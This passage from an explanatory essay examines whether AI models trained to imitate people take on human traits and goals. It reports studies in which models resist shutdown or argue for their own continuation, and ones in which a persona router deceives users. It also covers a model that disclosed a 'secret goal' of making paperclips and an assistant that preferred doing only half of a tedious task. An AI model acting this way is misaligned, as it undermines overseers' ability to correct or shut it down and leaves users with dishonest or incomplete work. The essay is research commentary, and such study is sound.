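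The fine-tuning method may also matter. The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, ordinary training that changes all the weights might not pass on traits in this way. The OpenAI results are hard to check on this point because the company doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

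The persona account fits these results less well. If the student inferred the author's character from the numbers, an equally capable model with a different base should be able to do the same. The effect requires a shared base model, which suggests that it is a side effect of similar weights. This is a risk when a model is trained on its predecessor's output, as in imitative amplification, because the teacher and student would usually share a base model. Inspecting the examples for signs of an unwanted trait would not be enough to prevent the student from acquiring it.

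### Is there anything behind the character?

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they describe several possibilities. In the operating system view, the network only runs the simulation, and all goals belong to the simulated character. In the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. The first view corresponds to the imitator described earlier that consults a model of Alice, and the second to the planner that has other goals but acts like her.

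A language model that simulates characters has a "router", a simple mechanism that picks which one to simulate. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a liar, or it could learn to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system deceives its users although no character in it lies, so a search for dishonest characters would find nothing.

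Finished models mostly behave like plain predictors when text doesn't look like a chat. Given only the words "Please write me a poem about cats", without the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 produced the rest of a computer file in which such a sentence might appear. This is evidence against the view that the network constantly pursues goals of its own. The coin experiment is evidence against the opposite extreme, that the network is still only a predictor after training. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may just carry over into other text, and they don't consider either result conclusive.

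Their account is also hard to refute. Chatbots make mistakes no person would make, such as confirming that 3 + 5 = 8 and then denying it in the next line. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a network that tries to portray a sensible character and fails. They may well be right, but if they count human-like behaviour as support and explain other behaviour as a failed portrayal, few observations could count against their account. Its best support comes from predictions that could have proved wrong, like the one about inoculation.

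### Would an imitator of people want to survive?

Yoshua Bengio thinks that training machines to imitate people is a mistake because the machines also pick up human biases, moral failings and the capacity to deceive. In *Introducing LawZero*, which presents the nonprofit he founded, he asks whether developers should continue this imitation as machines reach human levels of ability. Bengio and colleagues add that reinforcement learning from human ratings makes the problem worse, because it rewards answers for their effect on the reader.

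Self-preservation is the drive that worries them most, and experimenters have observed something like it. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models in charge of agents that needed energy in a simulated world. Nobody told the models to survive, yet all of them behaved as if survival mattered, some by looking after themselves and others by giving up resources for the group. The paper attributes this to human writing, which is full of reasoning about how to stay alive, but it infers that cause from the behaviour. A simulated world with food and offspring also resembles the setting of a survival story, and a model could play out such a story without having any drive to survive.

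*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) offers another explanation: staying switched on is an instrumental goal for any system that pursues its aims competently and knows enough about its situation. The paper cites researchers at Palisade, a group that tests whether models resist shutdown, who suspect that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming contributes to this resistance. If they are right, a model trained only by imitation would resist shutdown less.

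Fine-tuning on examples can produce the behaviour too. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on single answers in which an AI argues for its own continuation. When asked whether it is alive, for instance, the AI replies that it isn't in the biological sense, but that shutting it down would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. Another AI then tested the trained models in 36 scenarios, with conversations of up to eight turns, and the models still argued for their own continuation. In one conversation that a judge scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation, the model argued clearly for its survival but did not refuse instructions or deceive anyone.

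Imitation is therefore enough to produce self-preservation if the examples show a machine that wants to keep running. Ordinary text mostly shows people who want to live, and none of these experiments establishes that a base model applies that desire to itself.

Bengio's alternative is the predictor described earlier, which treats what people write as evidence about them. He compares today's models to an actor who imitates or pleases people, and the predictor to a scientist who only tries to explain them. The plan depends on correctly labelling every source as somebody's claim or as an established fact. Bengio and colleagues specify what that labelling must achieve but do not yet provide a method. A supporter of the operating system view could also object that a base model is already such a scientist, and that trouble starts only when somebody asks it to speak as one of the characters. Bengio's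 predictor, however, returns the probability that a statement is true and never speaks as anyone.

### Whose coffee?

Stuart Russell objects to copying even harmless human goals. In a talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (Russell, 2024), he argues that when a system learns to imitate something driven by goals, the simplest way for it to succeed is to have similar goals. The model will then pursue human goals for itself instead of helping people achieve theirs. His example is chatbots that try to persuade users to marry them, a normal human goal that is deviant in a machine.

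An earlier talk, *How Not To Destroy the World With AI* (2023), makes this more precise by distinguishing common goals from *indexical* ones. It doesn't matter who achieves a common goal, such as painting a wall or limiting climate change. An indexical goal refers to whoever has it, so a robot that drinks coffee doesn't help a person who wants a cup. Ruling the universe is also an indexical goal, which is why he thinks that copied indexical goals become more dangerous as systems become more capable.

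Russell's first step is the appeal to simplicity that Krueger made and that Cohen and Hutter disputed. The chess networks suggest that it holds only in part. His second step depends on whom the copied "I" refers to. Under the remote-control reading of imitation, a copycat predicts what Alice would do at the machine's controls. If she would order herself a coffee, the copycat has one delivered to her, so her indexical goal does no harm. A chatbot, however, has learned to speak as itself, so when it continues a sentence that begins "I want", the "I" refers to the Assistant.

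The preference for less tedious work that Wang and colleagues measured may be a small example of what Russell fears. Avoiding tedium makes sense for a person, but an assistant that would rather alphabetize only half of a long list is worse for the user. A partial reply from the persona account is that human writing also contains nurses, librarians and devoted friends, whose goals largely concern other people. Developers can try to select a character of that kind, although even these characters want some things for themselves, such as time off work.

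### The case for starting from people

Others think human-like motives are the best available basis for an aligned model. Wyeth, for example, argues that imitation is the easiest route to alignment. Marks and colleagues argue more practically that if a model's behaviour comes from characters in human text, its failures should come from familiar traits such as ambition or resentment. Researchers have a vast supply of text showing these traits, which they can use to find the corresponding patterns inside a network and monitor them. They would have no such guide for a system that learned its goals by reinforcement from scratch.

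Human text also contains bad examples for a machine to imitate. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", it continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training rewarded this goal. The researchers had in effect asked the model what an AI with a secret would be hiding, and it gave the best-known answer.

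One proposal is to give models better characters to imitate. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding more descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pre-training text made the finished assistant behave better, and that adding descriptions of malign ones made it behave worse. A model can also learn a behavior from descriptions alone, without a demonstration. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had never seen an example of Pangolin doing so.

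Some researchers doubt that a humanlike identity would be stable in a machine that had time to reflect on its situation. A person has one body and one continuous memory, while a chatbot may run as thousands of copies and forget each conversation. Marks and colleagues accept that an AI's ideal character should differ from a person's in such respects, and that it should be comfortable with being switched off or modified. Faithfully imitating nearly anyone would teach an AI the wrong attitude toward being switched off or modified, so developers have to decide what the right attitude is and write the examples themselves.
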